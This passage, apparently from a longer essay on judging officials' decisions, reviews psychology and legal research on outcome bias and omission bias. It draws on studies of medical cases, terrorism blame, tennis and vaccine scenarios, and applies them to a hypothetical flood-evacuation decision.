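A case in the second experiment is closer to Official B's. A woman had a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician had agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance was at least 20%. The available test detected 80% of cancers but gave a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. A positive result would have raised her chance of cancer to only about 17%, so the test could not have changed the treatment and the physician was right to skip it. On the 60-point scale, students rated skipping the test at −1.0 if she turned out to be healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer. But when Baron and Hershey repeated the case in their fourth experiment, the ratings were −10.5 and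 −11.0, so students disliked the decision almost as much when she was healthy as when she had cancer.

That fourth experiment tested whether students had taken "a bad decision" to mean one with a bad result. Twenty-nine students predicted how competent the physician would be in future, as if prospective patients would use the answer. The instructions stressed that someone else performed the operation, and the analysis left out ratings from students who thought outcomes should count. Good outcomes still raised predicted competence by 3.4 points on a 100-point scale. The effect is small, but an official's career may depend on such a prediction.

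In the last experiment, outcomes led students to prefer the worse decision maker. A class of 111 imagined another student choosing between two decks for them both. Each would get $20 for every red card drawn. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In two of the four versions, the student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched. Switching was sensible after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck was less than half red, but staying was better after a red card. Of the 29 who read that the student had won both times, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them again, and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the student had lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less.

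Baron and Hershey suspected that a bad outcome draws attention to the arguments against a decision, so that a death on the operating table makes the 8% risk seem more important. Students' ratings of the arguments supported this for physicians' decisions and the results of gambles, but not for patients' decisions or the tests, so it can only be part of the explanation. Some students thought of luck as a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome showed that the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

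### A larger replication

Twenty students is a small sample, and people who see both versions of a case can guess what the experiment is about. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. This is also closer to a real review, in which the reviewer sees only one outcome of the decision. In some versions the patient made the decision instead of the physician. The table gives the average ratings, on the scale from −3 to 3.

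| Study and decision maker | Operation succeeds | Operation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey, patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The replication found large effects, with an effect size (d) of 1.10 for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's. With a d of 1.10, the average rating after a success is higher than roughly 86% of the ratings after a failure. The same cases had given 0.53 and 0.21 in 1988. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the older ones come from pairs of ratings by the same person. This difference in design may well explain part of the increase, since someone who has already rated a decision has a reason to give the same answer again.

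In one study, people rated physicians and patients about equally after a success. After a failure, they were harsher on the physician, who had risked someone else's life. Officials also risk other people's lives whenever they hold off on acting, so people may judge them more harshly too, although the study did not include officials.

Even after a failure, the average rating stayed above zero, so the typical participant still thought the operation slightly more right than wrong. No group read the case without an outcome, so we cannot tell whether failure lowered the ratings, success raised them, or both.

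The replication and the original study found different views on whether outcomes should count. Most participants in the replication said they should, and only 44 of 705 answered below the midpoint of the scale. Those 44 still showed the bias, with a d of 0.64. Some participants may have taken "the outcome" to include the operation's possible outcomes, which should count. Unless that explains the result, the ex ante standard has less public support than the seven students in 1988 suggested, and a reviewer who applies it should expect to have to defend it as well as remind people of it.

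### Blame for failing to stop an attack

In *A policy maker's dilemma*, McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) studied how people would blame a government for failing to prevent terrorist attacks. In a pilot survey, they asked 60 students how the US Department of Homeland Security should set its budget. Fifty-five per cent wanted it to balance the likelihood of each attack against its consequences, and another 27% wanted it to concentrate on the most likely attacks. Only 1% thought it should prevent the attacks for which the public would blame it most.

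In the first study, 111 students rated how much they would blame the government if terrorists struck landmarks such as the Brooklyn Bridge with a hijacked plane, a truck bomb or a rocket launcher. The death toll was the same for each weapon. After an hour of unrelated questionnaires, the students rated how likely terrorists were to attempt each attack.

| Means of attack | Blame (0 to 6) | Likelihood (0 to 10) |
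|---|---|---|
| Hijacked plane | 3.50 | 3.69 |
| Truck bomb | 2.90 | 4.70 |
| Rocket launcher | 3.04 | 3.35 |

Students blamed the government most for the plane, although they thought the truck bomb was more likely. For each weapon, the correlation between students' ratings of blame and likelihood was close to zero (between .06 and .09).

A more charitable explanation is that the American government put great effort into securing aircraft after the attacks of September 2001, so another hijacking might point to a worse lapse than a truck bomb would. McGraw and colleagues later asked participants how easy it would be to prevent each of a different set of attacks, and the answers were unrelated to blame. But the government may have promised to stop even a threat that is hard to prevent. The researchers acknowledge that blame could be affected by beliefs about whether the government had invested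 enough or had spent the money incompetently.

The participants in the second study were members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose profession is to weigh outcomes by their probabilities. They rated 14 possible attacks for either blame or likelihood, then said how high a priority each attack should have in the budget. Of the 323 who volunteered, 293 finished. Their budget priorities had an average correlation of .63 with blame but only .23 with likelihood.

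In the third study, 115 adults considered 12 attacks, ranging from one on computer networks to a nuclear explosion. Separate groups rated blame, severity, likelihood, budget priority and how upsetting each attack would be. Average blame correlated with severity at .91. Some of this link is reasonable, because a larger loss lowers the action threshold, and an official should take more trouble over a nuclear device than over a small bomb. But probability matters just as much to the threshold, so blame should also have risen with likelihood. The correlation between them was −.38, which was not statistically significant.

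The fourth study tested whether people would take likelihood into account if they were told it. Some of its 180 participants saw each of the 12 attacks ranked from most to least likely, supposedly by experts. The correlation between an attack's rank and the budget priority people wanted the government to give it beforehand went from .03 without the ranks to −.67 with them, which means that likelier attacks received higher priority. The correlation between rank and blame barely changed, from .00 without the ranks to −.03 with them.

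This evidence is thin because each group had only about 18 people. The change in budget priorities was significant only on a one-sided test, and the comparison between budget and blame fell just short of the usual standard for significance. Participants also saw ranks rather than probabilities, so nobody was told that an attack had been, say, a one-in-a-thousand risk. Every attack was imaginary, and none of the four studies compared an attack that happened with one that did not. The studies therefore show that participants took little account of probability when assigning blame, a pattern outcome bias would produce, but they do not measure outcome bias itself.

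Still, the results suggest that officials may not escape blame after an attack by saying that the risk was low. Condoleezza Rice, then the US national security adviser, offered this kind of defence in May 2002, when she said she did not think anybody could have predicted that hijackers would use a plane as a missile. McGraw and colleagues conclude that citing likelihoods can persuade people before an attack but not after it. They suggest appointing homeland security officials for life or for fixed terms, as many judges are. This would protect the officials but would not correct anyone's judgment.

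### When a bad result is fair evidence

Some lawyers think that psychologists are too quick to call using outcomes to judge decisions a bias. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts should consider outcomes more often than they do, because bad decisions produce bad results more often than good decisions do. In its example, half of 200 decisions are good. Three quarters of the good decisions turn out well, and three quarters of the bad ones turn out badly. Before knowing the result, a juror should put the chance that a given decision was bad at 50%. After a bad result, the chance is 75%, because 75 of the 100 bad results come from bad decisions.

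The size of the change depends on how much more often bad decisions lead to the result than good ones do. For example, suppose that in the river town, 20% of officials are careless and never open the forecast, while the other 80% read it and hold only when the risk is low. Floods follow 3% of the careless officials' decisions to hold and 1% of the careful officials'. The reviewer does not know which kind of official made the decision.

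Out of 1,000 decisions to hold, careless officials make 200, of which 6 lead to floods. Careful officials make the other 800, of which 8 lead to floods. So after a flood, the chance that the official was careless is 6 in 14, or about 43%. This is more than twice the original 20%, and a good reason to open an inquiry. But the official is still more likely to have been careful, so the flood alone does not justify a finding against her.

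False alarms provide much weaker evidence. Suppose that 20% of officials who evacuate are panicky and order an evacuation when the risk is only 1%, while the rest do so at 5%, as Official A did. A dry night follows 99% of the panicky evacuations and 95% of the sound ones. After a dry night, the chance that the official is panicky rises from 20% to just under 21%. A reviewer who thinks much less of A after a single false alarm can't justify this by saying that the outcome was evidence.

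How a harm happened can be better evidence of fault than how severe it was. *Hindsight Evidence* contrasts a surgical sponge left in a patient's abdomen with a fatal heart attack after surgery. The death is worse, but the sponge is stronger evidence of carelessness, because careful surgeons sometimes lose patients to heart attacks but almost never leave sponges behind. By the same reasoning, a small flood through a gate that nobody closed is stronger evidence against the official than a large flood over the top of the levee.

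This defence of using outcomes fails if the reviewer already has all the information the official had. *Hindsight Evidence* gives the example of a father who puts half of his children's money on black at roulette. Everyone knows that the chance of losing is 52.6%, so we learn nothing more about his prudence from whether he wins or loses. Similarly, the 43% no longer applies once B's file shows that he read a forecast of 1% and had no other warning.

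Outcomes also cannot settle disputes about values. In the essay's example, one treatment costs $1,000,000 and has a 25% chance of saving a life, and another costs $50,000 and has a 15% chance. Whether the patient lives cannot show which treatment was the better use of money. Likewise, the fact that a flood occurred cannot show how much trade a town should give up to avoid a 1% risk.

The defence does not account for Baron and Hershey's results, at least for the roulette wheel. Participants could have doubted what they read about the decision maker's knowledge, but Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who rejects such information without a good reason is still making a biased judgment. The doubt is a little more reasonable in the heart case, so some of the effect that Aiyer and colleagues found may come from people guessing that there was a mistake the case did not mention.

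### The dispute over moral luck

Another defence is that outcomes can affect blame even when they are not evidence about the decision. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem moral luck in the 1970s. Two drivers neglect their brakes. One kills a child who runs in front of his car, and the other gets home safely. Most people would blame the first driver more, although the only difference between the two was beyond their control.

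One side holds that people deserve blame only for what they can control, so the two drivers are equally blameworthy and we are wrong to react more strongly to the first. The other side replies that we are responsible for what we actually do, and only one driver killed a child. They add that no one fully controls their own character or the situations they face, so if we excuse everything that depends on luck, we may have nobody left to blame.

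The experiments lend some support to the view that luck should not affect blame. As an earlier section reported, the vast majority of people find a lucky and an unlucky agent equally blameworthy when they compare the two. A believer in moral luck could answer that the comparison pressures people to be consistent, and doesn't show that their separate judgments were wrong. Even so, a reviewer should at least hesitate to publish a verdict they would give up after seeing the same decision turn out well by luck.

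The dispute over moral luck may matter less for an official like B than it seems to. Both drivers were at fault before the child appeared, and the question is how much luck should add to that fault. B was right to hold at a 1% risk, so he has no fault to add to. He may feel terrible about the flood, as a careful driver would after an unavoidable accident, but he doesn't deserve blame for it. Moral luck matters more for an official who held at a 30% risk. If her town floods, people who believe in moral luck can consistently blame her more than a colleague who took the same risk but had no flood. They would still have to agree that the two decisions were equally bad.

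Baron and Hershey avoided the dispute over moral luck by asking about the quality of thinking instead of blame or responsibility. They also argue that punishing by results can be practical, because we seldom know exactly what someone knew and because a general rule may set a clearer precedent for others. Moral luck cannot explain why students blamed the government more for the hijacked plane than for the truck bomb, since the death tolls were equal.

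### Near misses

Outcome bias also leads people to excuse bad decisions that turn out well. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, define a near miss as an event that had some real chance of ending in disaster but, by luck, did not. They study near misses as one reason people are unprepared for known hazards such as hurricanes. People who see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimate the danger and take more risk next time, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more care.

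Organisations can also judge decisions by their outcomes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) propose that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer, although the calculated risk may be no lower.

In the river town, an official who holds at a 30% flood risk makes a very bad decision, because her expected loss is 120 if she holds and 10 if she evacuates. But 70% of the time no flood comes, and if she holds at the same risk on three separate nights, she has a 34% chance of avoiding a flood every time. A reviewer who looked only at those results would see an official with steady nerves who had spared the town three needless evacuations, and she might come to see herself that way too.

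Surviving a risk sometimes teaches us something. If nobody knew whether the levee could hold water at a certain height, a night when it held is evidence that it can, but also that the river can rise that far. So after a near miss, the reviewer should ask the same questions as after a flood, including what the forecast was and why the official held off.

### Hiding the outcome

The surest way to keep an outcome from influencing reviewers is not to tell them what it was. In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, the planning committee did not know the outcome, and its members were much less likely to want the flood precaution than jurors were to fault the city for not taking it. This is good evidence that knowing the outcome changes verdicts, though the difference reflects hindsight bias as well as outcome bias.

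Courts occasionally keep the outcome of a decision from jurors. *Hindsight Evidence* describes *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), in which a police officer had shot a driver who reached into his coat. The driver had no weapon. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit held that the jury should not learn this, because it should not have more information than the officer had when he fired. The dissenting judges answered that knowing the driver was unarmed could help jurors decide how he had moved and whether to believe the officer.

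Both sides were partly right, because hiding the outcome from reviewers also hides any evidence it gives about the facts. This loss matters most when the only account of the decision comes from the person under review, and much less when there is a dated forecast and a log of calls.

In most reviews of disasters, hiding the outcome is impractical. A plaintiff in a negligence case must prove that she suffered harm, so the jury always knows something went wrong. A judge sitting without a jury has to hear evidence before she can decide to ignore it. Everyone in B's region knows about the flood.

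An inquiry could recruit a panel from far away, change the names and mix B's file with files from nights when nothing happened. The clerk who prepares the files should end each one at the hour of the decision and, ideally, not know the outcome. A clerk who knew it might include an unusually long section on levee seepage, which would reveal the outcome to the panel. No study described here has tried this with real officials.

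### Splitting the proceedings

Courts can also divide a trial into stages, a practice called bifurcation. The jury usually decides first whether the defendant was at fault, and hears about the extent of the damage only if it finds fault. This is easier than hiding the outcome altogether, but jurors in the first stage still know that an accident happened.

Knowing that harm occurred may be enough to bias people's judgments. In the railway experiment by Hastie, Schkade and Payne, people who knew of an accident judged more harshly, however large or small the damage. In a study by McGraw and colleagues, half of the students read that attacks would kill about 50 people and half read about 300, and the two groups assigned similar blame. When participants are split this way, each group sees only one level of harm and has no other to compare it with.

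A split could still help by keeping out distressing evidence. McGraw and colleagues cite mock trials in which gruesome photographs made jurors angrier with the defendant and more willing to find him culpable. Before hearing from bereaved families, an inquiry could likewise decide whether officials should have ordered an evacuation. Families might reasonably object to being put second, so the inquiry would have to explain that hearing from them later does not mean they matter less.

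### Rating the decision first

The remaining option is to have someone rate the decision before the result is known. The evidence for this is indirect. Many of Baron and Hershey's students repeated their first rating when the same case came back with a different ending, which suggests that people are somewhat less influenced by the outcome once they have written down a rating. Aiyer and colleagues also cite Sezer and others (2016), who reduced outcome bias by drawing people's attention to the decision maker's intentions before they gave a rating. Neither study tested reviewers who had committed to a rating before learning the result.

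To keep the outcome from changing the rating, the inquiry needs a rule about when the reviewer may revise it. A sensible rule would allow a revision only if the reviewer names a fact that the official knew or should have known at the time. The flooding of the town would not justify a revision, but the reviewer could cite an upstream gauge that had been broken since Sunday and that the official had not asked about, even if the reviewer discovered this only because of the flood.

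The difficulty is that somebody must rate each decision before its outcome is known. An emergency office could have a duty officer grade each decision within the hour, but decisions to hold off are easy to miss, since holding off by default may leave no order to grade. And an officer who concludes that the mayor is making a mistake should telephone her rather than file the grade for a later inquiry.

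## Why harmful acts draw more blame than equally harmful omissions

Hiding the outcome from a reviewer does not reduce omission bias, because he still knows whether the official acted. Suppose he reads two files. In one, an official ordered an evacuation that she expected to cause four deaths on the roads. In the other, an official gave no order and expected four people to drown in the river. Both officials expected the same number of deaths, but many reviewers would judge the first more harshly.

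### The tennis player and the salad dressing

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, ran some of the earliest experiments on this difference in blame. They accept that it usually makes sense to blame acts more. Someone who fails to prevent a harm may not have known about it, and someone who makes the effort to cause one probably wanted it more. So they wrote stories in which a person knows the same facts and wants the same outcome whether he acts or not.

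In one story, John West, the best player at his tennis club, reaches the final of its annual tournament against the champion Ivan Lendl. The winner gets $20,000 and the loser $10,000. By tradition, the finalists have dinner at the club the night before. John remembers that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's house dressing contains it. If Lendl eats the dressing, a stomach ache will probably keep him up much of the night, and John will have a chance of winning. The waiter then asks Lendl which dressing he would like.

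In one ending, John recommends the house dressing before Lendl has chosen. In another, Lendl orders the Italian dressing and John persuades him to switch. In a third, Lendl picks the house dressing himself and John says nothing, although he realises that a warning would make Lendl switch. In all three, Lendl falls ill and John wins. Three more endings are the same, except that Lendl wins anyway.

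Fifty-seven students saw all the endings side by side, rated John's immorality on a 100-point scale and wrote down their reasons. Thirty-seven (65%) rated his silence less bad than either recommendation, and only one rated it worse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident protects the guilty driver, either by lying to the police or by telling them nothing. Thirty-nine students (68%) judged silence less harshly than lying. Students who made a distinction rated acting and staying silent about 28 points apart on average.

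Outcome bias was less common in the same ratings. Only 8 of the 57 students judged John more harshly when his plan worked than when it failed. Seeing the cases together, most students ignored the result, but most still distinguished between speaking and keeping quiet. Many people therefore seem to stand by this distinction after thinking about it, which makes it harder to dismiss as a careless mistake.

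In a further experiment, which made John's intention even plainer, he is about to recommend the house dressing when Lendl orders it himself. Of 36 participants, 33 agreed that John's intention was the same as if he had spoken. Ten of those 33 still judged speaking more immoral, and none judged silence more immoral. Spranca and colleagues acknowledge that in most of their experiments, most people made no distinction between acts and omissions.

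They also asked 48 people to make the decision themselves. An infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment would prevent this but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. A second version swapped the two risks. Participants rated both options from the position of a physician, a patient and a public health official deciding for many patients. On a scale from −100 to 100, averaged over both versions, they rated doing nothing 23 points higher than treating as the official, 14 points higher as the patient and 11 points higher as the physician, but the differences between roles were not statistically significant. When treatment was safer, 13% of the comparisons still favoured doing nothing. One participant explained that if the treatment went wrong, "the blame would be yours".

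### A replication with one ending each

Someone reviewing a real decision usually sees one case, without a matching one to compare it with. In a preregistered replication, *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) therefore gave each of 313 Americans only one ending of each story. When Lendl fell ill and lost, participants rated John's immorality at an average of 78 out of 100 if he had recommended the dressing and 64 if he had kept quiet. The effect size (d) was 0.45 for the tennis story and 0.47 for the witness story. Participants also awarded the victim more compensation when the harm came from an act.

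Participants who read only one ending cannot see that the intention is the same in the others. They thought John and the witness intended the harm less when they kept quiet (d = 0.28 and 0.58), although the stories gave them the same motive either way. Some of the extra blame for acts may therefore come from a mistaken guess about motive. A reviewer can make the same mistake if the file says little about why an official held off.

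### A vaccine that kills some children

The experiments closest to an evacuation decision are about vaccines. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 students to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease completely, but its side effects kill some children, who are not necessarily the ones the disease would have killed. Each student gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they thought the government should make the vaccine compulsory.

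A vaccine that kills up to 9 in 10,000 children still saves lives overall. Only 9% of the students would accept a death rate that high, while 57% gave a figure between 1 and 8, and 23% would accept no deaths at all. The students then considered a version in which the vaccine killed only children who would have died of the disease anyway. It saved the same number of lives, but 47% accepted the maximum rate. The risk of killing a child who would otherwise have lived had troubled many of them.

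In a second experiment, students gave the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would vaccinate their own child against a flu that kills 10 in 10,000, and the highest at which they would support a law requiring vaccination. The table shows the average limits for some versions of the experiment, in deaths per 10,000 vaccinated children.

| What students learned about the vaccine | Own child | Law |
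|---|---|---|
| Its side effects can kill | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Only 1 child in 100 is susceptible to fatal side effects, and no test is available | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| The susceptible children have too much of a certain body chemical, and no test is available | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| It has no side effects but sometimes fails to prevent the flu | 7.1 | 6.8 |

The second and third versions made students more reluctant to vaccinate by drawing attention to a fact that nobody could find out, even though a child's overall risk was the same. An official may be in the same position if she knows the journey will kill some frail residents but cannot tell which ones.

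An evacuation order resembles the vaccine because it will kill some people. Suppose a flood would drown 200 people in a town of 10,000, and the chance of a flood tonight is 5%. If the official doesn't order an evacuation, 10 people will die on average. Evacuating prevents all the drownings but causes four deaths on the journey. The order saves six lives on average, but the four who die may not be people who would have drowned.

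The order is harder to defend than the vaccine in one respect. Without vaccination, the disease always kills about ten in every 10,000 children, but on 95% of such nights no one drowns in the river. The reviewer then sees four deaths and no flood.

If only deaths count, the action threshold in this town is 4/200, or 2%. The average student would support the law only if the vaccine killed no more than 5.8 children for every 10 that the flu would kill. Such a student counts a death from the vaccine as about 1.7 deaths from the flu. A reviewer who gave deaths from an evacuation the same extra weight would raise the threshold to about 3.5%. A reviewer who accepted no deaths from an evacuation could never approve this one, even if a flood were certain.

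Some people have opposed seeding hurricanes to weaken them, even though seeding was expected to reduce the damage overall. They argued that the remaining damage would fall on different people and that decision makers would be "responsible" for it. Ritov and Baron cite a 1972 paper by Howard, Matheson and North on this case.

### The dispute over the vaccination results

Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb criticised this research in a 2003 paper whose title includes the questions "Where's the 'omission'? Where's the 'bias'?" According to a summary by Jamison and colleagues, Connolly and Reb argued that vaccination is too complex a dilemma to be a fair test, and that some people hold fixed beliefs about life and death that no ratio of risks will change. They also thought that asking people whether they would vaccinate would be more accurate than making them balance death rates. They doubted that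 findings from people who compare several cases would hold when each person sees only one.

Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov replied in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (2004). According to Jamison and colleagues, Baron and Ritov agreed that a difference between the two designs would be interesting if real, but did not expect the bias to disappear when people were aware of it. In other work, Baron and Ritov defended side-by-side comparison as the way to hold intention constant.

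In the replication, the difference appeared among people who saw only one ending each, which resolves the last criticism for the tennis and witness stories. The replication does not settle whether the vaccine studies measured the bias well, and the critics have a point there. Someone who wanted only to save lives would answer 9 or 10 on the studies' scale of 0 to 10, so confused or careless answers could only make people look more reluctant to vaccinate.

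The last row of the table shows that this matters. That vaccine killed nobody, yet students still set an average limit of 6.8 for the law when they could have gone almost to 10. Only the further drop from 6.8 to 5.8 clearly reflects a dislike of killing by vaccine. On that measure, a death from the vaccine counts as about 1.2 deaths from the flu, and the threshold for the evacuation rises from 2% to only 2.4%. (The shortfall from 10 to 6.8 may include some general reluctance to act, so 1.2 could be too low.)

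Students' dislike of compulsion may explain some individual refusals, but it can't explain the main result. One student wrote that the government can't force parents to give a child a vaccine that could kill. But vaccination was just as compulsory when the vaccine killed only children who would have died anyway, and 68% of the students then accepted more deaths. Students also didn't set stricter limits for the law than for their own child.

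### How large the difference is

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), a preregistered meta-analysis of 49 effects from 21 samples, gives an average effect size (g) of 0.45. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person judging a harmful act is harsher than about 67% of people judging an equally harmful omission, compared with 50% if there were no omission bias.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.77. At the lower end, the average judge of an act would be harsher than 56% of those judging the omission, a difference few reviewers would notice. At the upper end, the figure is 78%. The effect therefore seems real on average, but its size is very uncertain.

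Some tests suggested that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, which would make the true average smaller than 0.45. Other tests found no sign of this, and the effect remained after most corrections for it. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. This suggests that a reviewer deciding whom to blame is more likely to show the bias than an official choosing what to do. There were too few studies to establish what makes the effect larger or smaller, although the responsibilities of a person's role may be one factor.

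### Why people blame acts more

The best-supported explanation is that people see acts as causing harm more than omissions do. Of the students who judged John's silence more leniently, 26 gave clear answers about causation, and 22 of those said that he did more to cause the illness when he recommended the dressing and that this justified judging him more harshly. One wrote that when John stays silent, he doesn't plant the seed but "just lets it grow".

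But they may have blamed John first and found the reason afterwards. People's judgments of causes depend partly on whom they disapprove of. In an experiment by Mark Alicke, people held a speeding driver more responsible for a crash if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present.

Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, dealt with this problem by including cases in which nobody was to blame. A man drives to the theatre with a cord hanging from his car. In one version, the cord knocks a rock off a cliff. In the other, the rock is about to fall anyway, and the cord would stop it if he slowed down, but he doesn't. They found that the difference between acting and not acting affects how people assign causes even in cases like these. They conclude that it affects moral judgment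 mainly by changing how people assign causes.

People seem to judge whether someone caused a harm by asking whether it would have happened without that person. Spranca and colleagues described a soldier who avoids a difficult mission by letting a radio message get lost. In one version, the antenna points the wrong way and he leaves it. In the other, he happens to be standing in front of it and does not move. He does nothing in either version, but 14 of 27 participants thought it worse to stay in the way. With the badly aimed antenna, the message would have been lost even if he had been elsewhere.

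By this reasoning, the river would have flooded the town even if the mayor had never been born, but nobody would have crashed on the evacuation route without her order. Spranca and colleagues answer that she was there and knew of the danger, and that what matters is whether another option open to her would have changed the outcome.

People may also blame harmful acts more because acts reveal intentions more clearly. This explanation probably accounts for part of the difference when people see only one ending, but not when they agree that the intention was the same. It also implies that helpful acts should earn extra credit, since they would reveal good intentions just as clearly. Spranca's team tested this with a story about a railway mechanic who can switch a runaway train between a track where two men are working and one where three are. Of 32 participants, 21 ranked switching the train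 towards the three men as worse than letting it roll towards three. When switching saved a man, only 10 ranked it as better than inaction with the same result, and 9 ranked it as worse.

Baron and Ritov report a similar pattern in *Reference points and omission bias*. Their participants always judged acts worse than omissions when they led to the worse outcome, but the difference shrank or reversed when they led to the better one. An official who orders an evacuation may therefore get extra blame if it goes badly without getting as much extra credit if it goes well. Her intentions cannot justify this treatment, since nobody thinks she wanted evacuees to crash.

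People may also blame acts more because societies have more rules against doing harm than rules requiring people to prevent it. Researchers in Australia tested this idea with 210 players in a game for real money. In one version, a player could press a red button to gain 40 units, which cost another player 120. Two others could undo the loss by pressing green buttons, at a shared cost of 40. A player with nothing at stake then proposed fines for pressing red and for failing to press green, and the victim accepted or rejected them.

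Most groups punished pressing red more heavily. Afterwards, 51% of players said it was fairer to punish the harmful act than the omission, 30% said the two were equally fair, and 19% said it was fairer to punish the omission. Players who most strongly favored punishing the act spent an estimated 2.6 units more on punishing an act than an omission, compared with 0.6 for players who considered both equally fair. This fits the explanation from rules, but players gave their opinions after they had punished, so they may have been justifying what they had already done.

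In a second study with 138 players, people rated pressing red as more of a cause than not pressing green, but those who saw a larger difference did not clearly punish acts more. The study had only 23 groups and could easily have missed a connection, so it is weak evidence against the causal explanation.

If rules explain part of the difference in blame, a written protocol could reduce it. Where the protocol requires evacuation above a 5% risk, an official who does not evacuate at 10% breaks a rule, as does one who orders a forbidden evacuation. None of these experiments tested such a protocol.

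Omissions may also draw less blame because they are harder to prove. An air traffic controller who says nothing before a collision may have been unconscious, whereas a false all-clear would be recorded. Peter DeScioli and other psychologists have found that people condemn omissions more when these leave a physical trace. But problems of proof can't be the whole explanation, because in the Australian game everyone could see who had failed to press green, and players still punished them less.

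Omissions are still hard to prove in real reviews, because an official who holds off by default may leave no record. An emergency office can partly correct this by logging each decision to hold off and the forecast it relied on.

### Choosing an omission to escape blame

People who know that others excuse omissions can take advantage of it. In *The Omission Strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) let online players take either 10 or 90 cents from a stranger who had been given a dollar. If a player let a 15-second timer run out, the player received 85 cents and the stranger was left with nothing, which was worse for both than if the player had taken 90 cents.

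When nobody could punish them, 28% of players let the time run out, compared with 51% when a third person could deduct up to 30 cents from their payment. In a second experiment, which also offered an even split, the share rose from 21% to 49%. In the first experiment, punishers deducted about 21 cents from players who took 90 cents, leaving them with 69 on average, and 14 cents from players who got 85 cents by letting the time run out, leaving them with about 71. In a follow-up in which players could reach the 85-cent result only by choosing it, punishers deducted 30 cents.

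DeScioli and colleagues conclude that choosing an omission is a strategy rather than a bias. That may be true of the person choosing, but the strategy works only because judges are lenient toward omissions, and it left the stranger with nothing instead of 10 cents. The people who lost money, however, rated the two ways of taking it about equally wrong. Residents whose homes have flooded may likewise care less than an outside reviewer whether the mayor made a decision or let the deadline pass.

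### Whether doing harm is worse than allowing it

Calling this pattern a bias assumes that acts and omissions with the same consequences deserve the same judgment. Many philosophers disagree and defend the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Almost everyone thinks a surgeon must let five patients die rather than kill a healthy visitor whose organs would save them. Defenders of the doctrine say that a person's claim not to be killed is stronger than anyone's claim to be rescued. They add that without such a difference, failing to save a distant stranger could be as bad as murder.

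Spranca and colleagues side with critics such as Jonathan Bennett, who argued that one of the few clear differences between acts and omissions is the number of ways to bring about the result. John can get Lendl to eat the dressing in only a few ways but can fail to stop him in countless ways, and it is hard to see why this difference should matter morally. Spranca and colleagues also object that the doctrine rests on intuitions about cases, which may be products of the bias. This objection is less decisive than it looks, because the view that only consequences matter also has to rest on something, and many people find the surgeon's case more convincing than any theory.

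Ritov and Baron make an argument that applies more directly to evacuations. Suppose someone must either kill five people or let ten die, all drawn at random from the same population. Everyone's chance of dying is twice as high if he does nothing, so everyone would want him to act. The same reasoning applies in a town where flooding and road accidents threaten all residents equally.

A defender of the doctrine can accept this and still condemn the surgeon, because the healthy visitor was in no danger until the surgeon chose him. The surgeon also needs the visitor's death to save the others, whereas deaths on an evacuation route are a side effect that saves nobody. Many philosophers think it is worse to use a harm as a means than to cause it as a side effect, and Cushman and Young note that ordinary people tend to judge the same way.

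The doctrine gives more reason to hesitate when the order endangers people who gain nothing from it. Suppose a family lives on high ground and the evacuation sends the whole town's traffic past their door. They would not choose this extra risk for their own sake. The official may still be right to give the order, but she needs to justify the risk to them, and she can't say that the order made everyone safer.

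### When a reviewer may call it a bias

When one official acts and another does not, a reviewer can fairly say that judging the first more harshly is biased if the only reason for doing so is that the first acted. The two must have had the same knowledge, intentions and duties, and their choices must have carried equal expected harm to people in similar positions. If anything else differs, the harsher verdict may be reasonable. For example, an official who ordered an evacuation without checking whether the road was open deserves more criticism than one who decided against evacuating after reading every forecast.

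A reviewer who believes, after reflection, that doing harm is worse in itself than allowing it is harder to classify. Spranca and colleagues define a bias as a way of thinking that prevents people from achieving their goals, including helping others. On that definition, someone can have the bias without admitting it. But this assumes that the reviewer's goal is to reduce harm, and such a reviewer would say that is only one of his goals. They also concede that people might judge better overall by always respecting the distinction between acts and omissions than by trying to reason it away, although they doubt it.

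Such a reviewer should treat his belief as a value judgment. Before opening the files, he can write down how much more a death caused by an order counts than one caused by the lack of an order, and then use that figure for every official. In the town where evacuating causes four deaths and a flood would drown 200, a weight of 1.5 raises the flood probability that justifies evacuating from 2% to 3%, so an order given at 5% is still correct. He could condemn that order only if he counted each evacuation death as more than two and a half drownings.

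## When officials are blamed more for failing to act

Most of the people described in those experiments had no special duty to protect their victims. John West, for example, was Lendl's opponent and wasn't responsible for Lendl's diet. A mayor, however, has accepted a job that includes protecting her town. The average omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations reported in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* may therefore be a poor guide to how people judge her. In some circumstances, they may even blame her more for not giving an order than for giving one that goes wrong.

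### When the person has a duty to the victim

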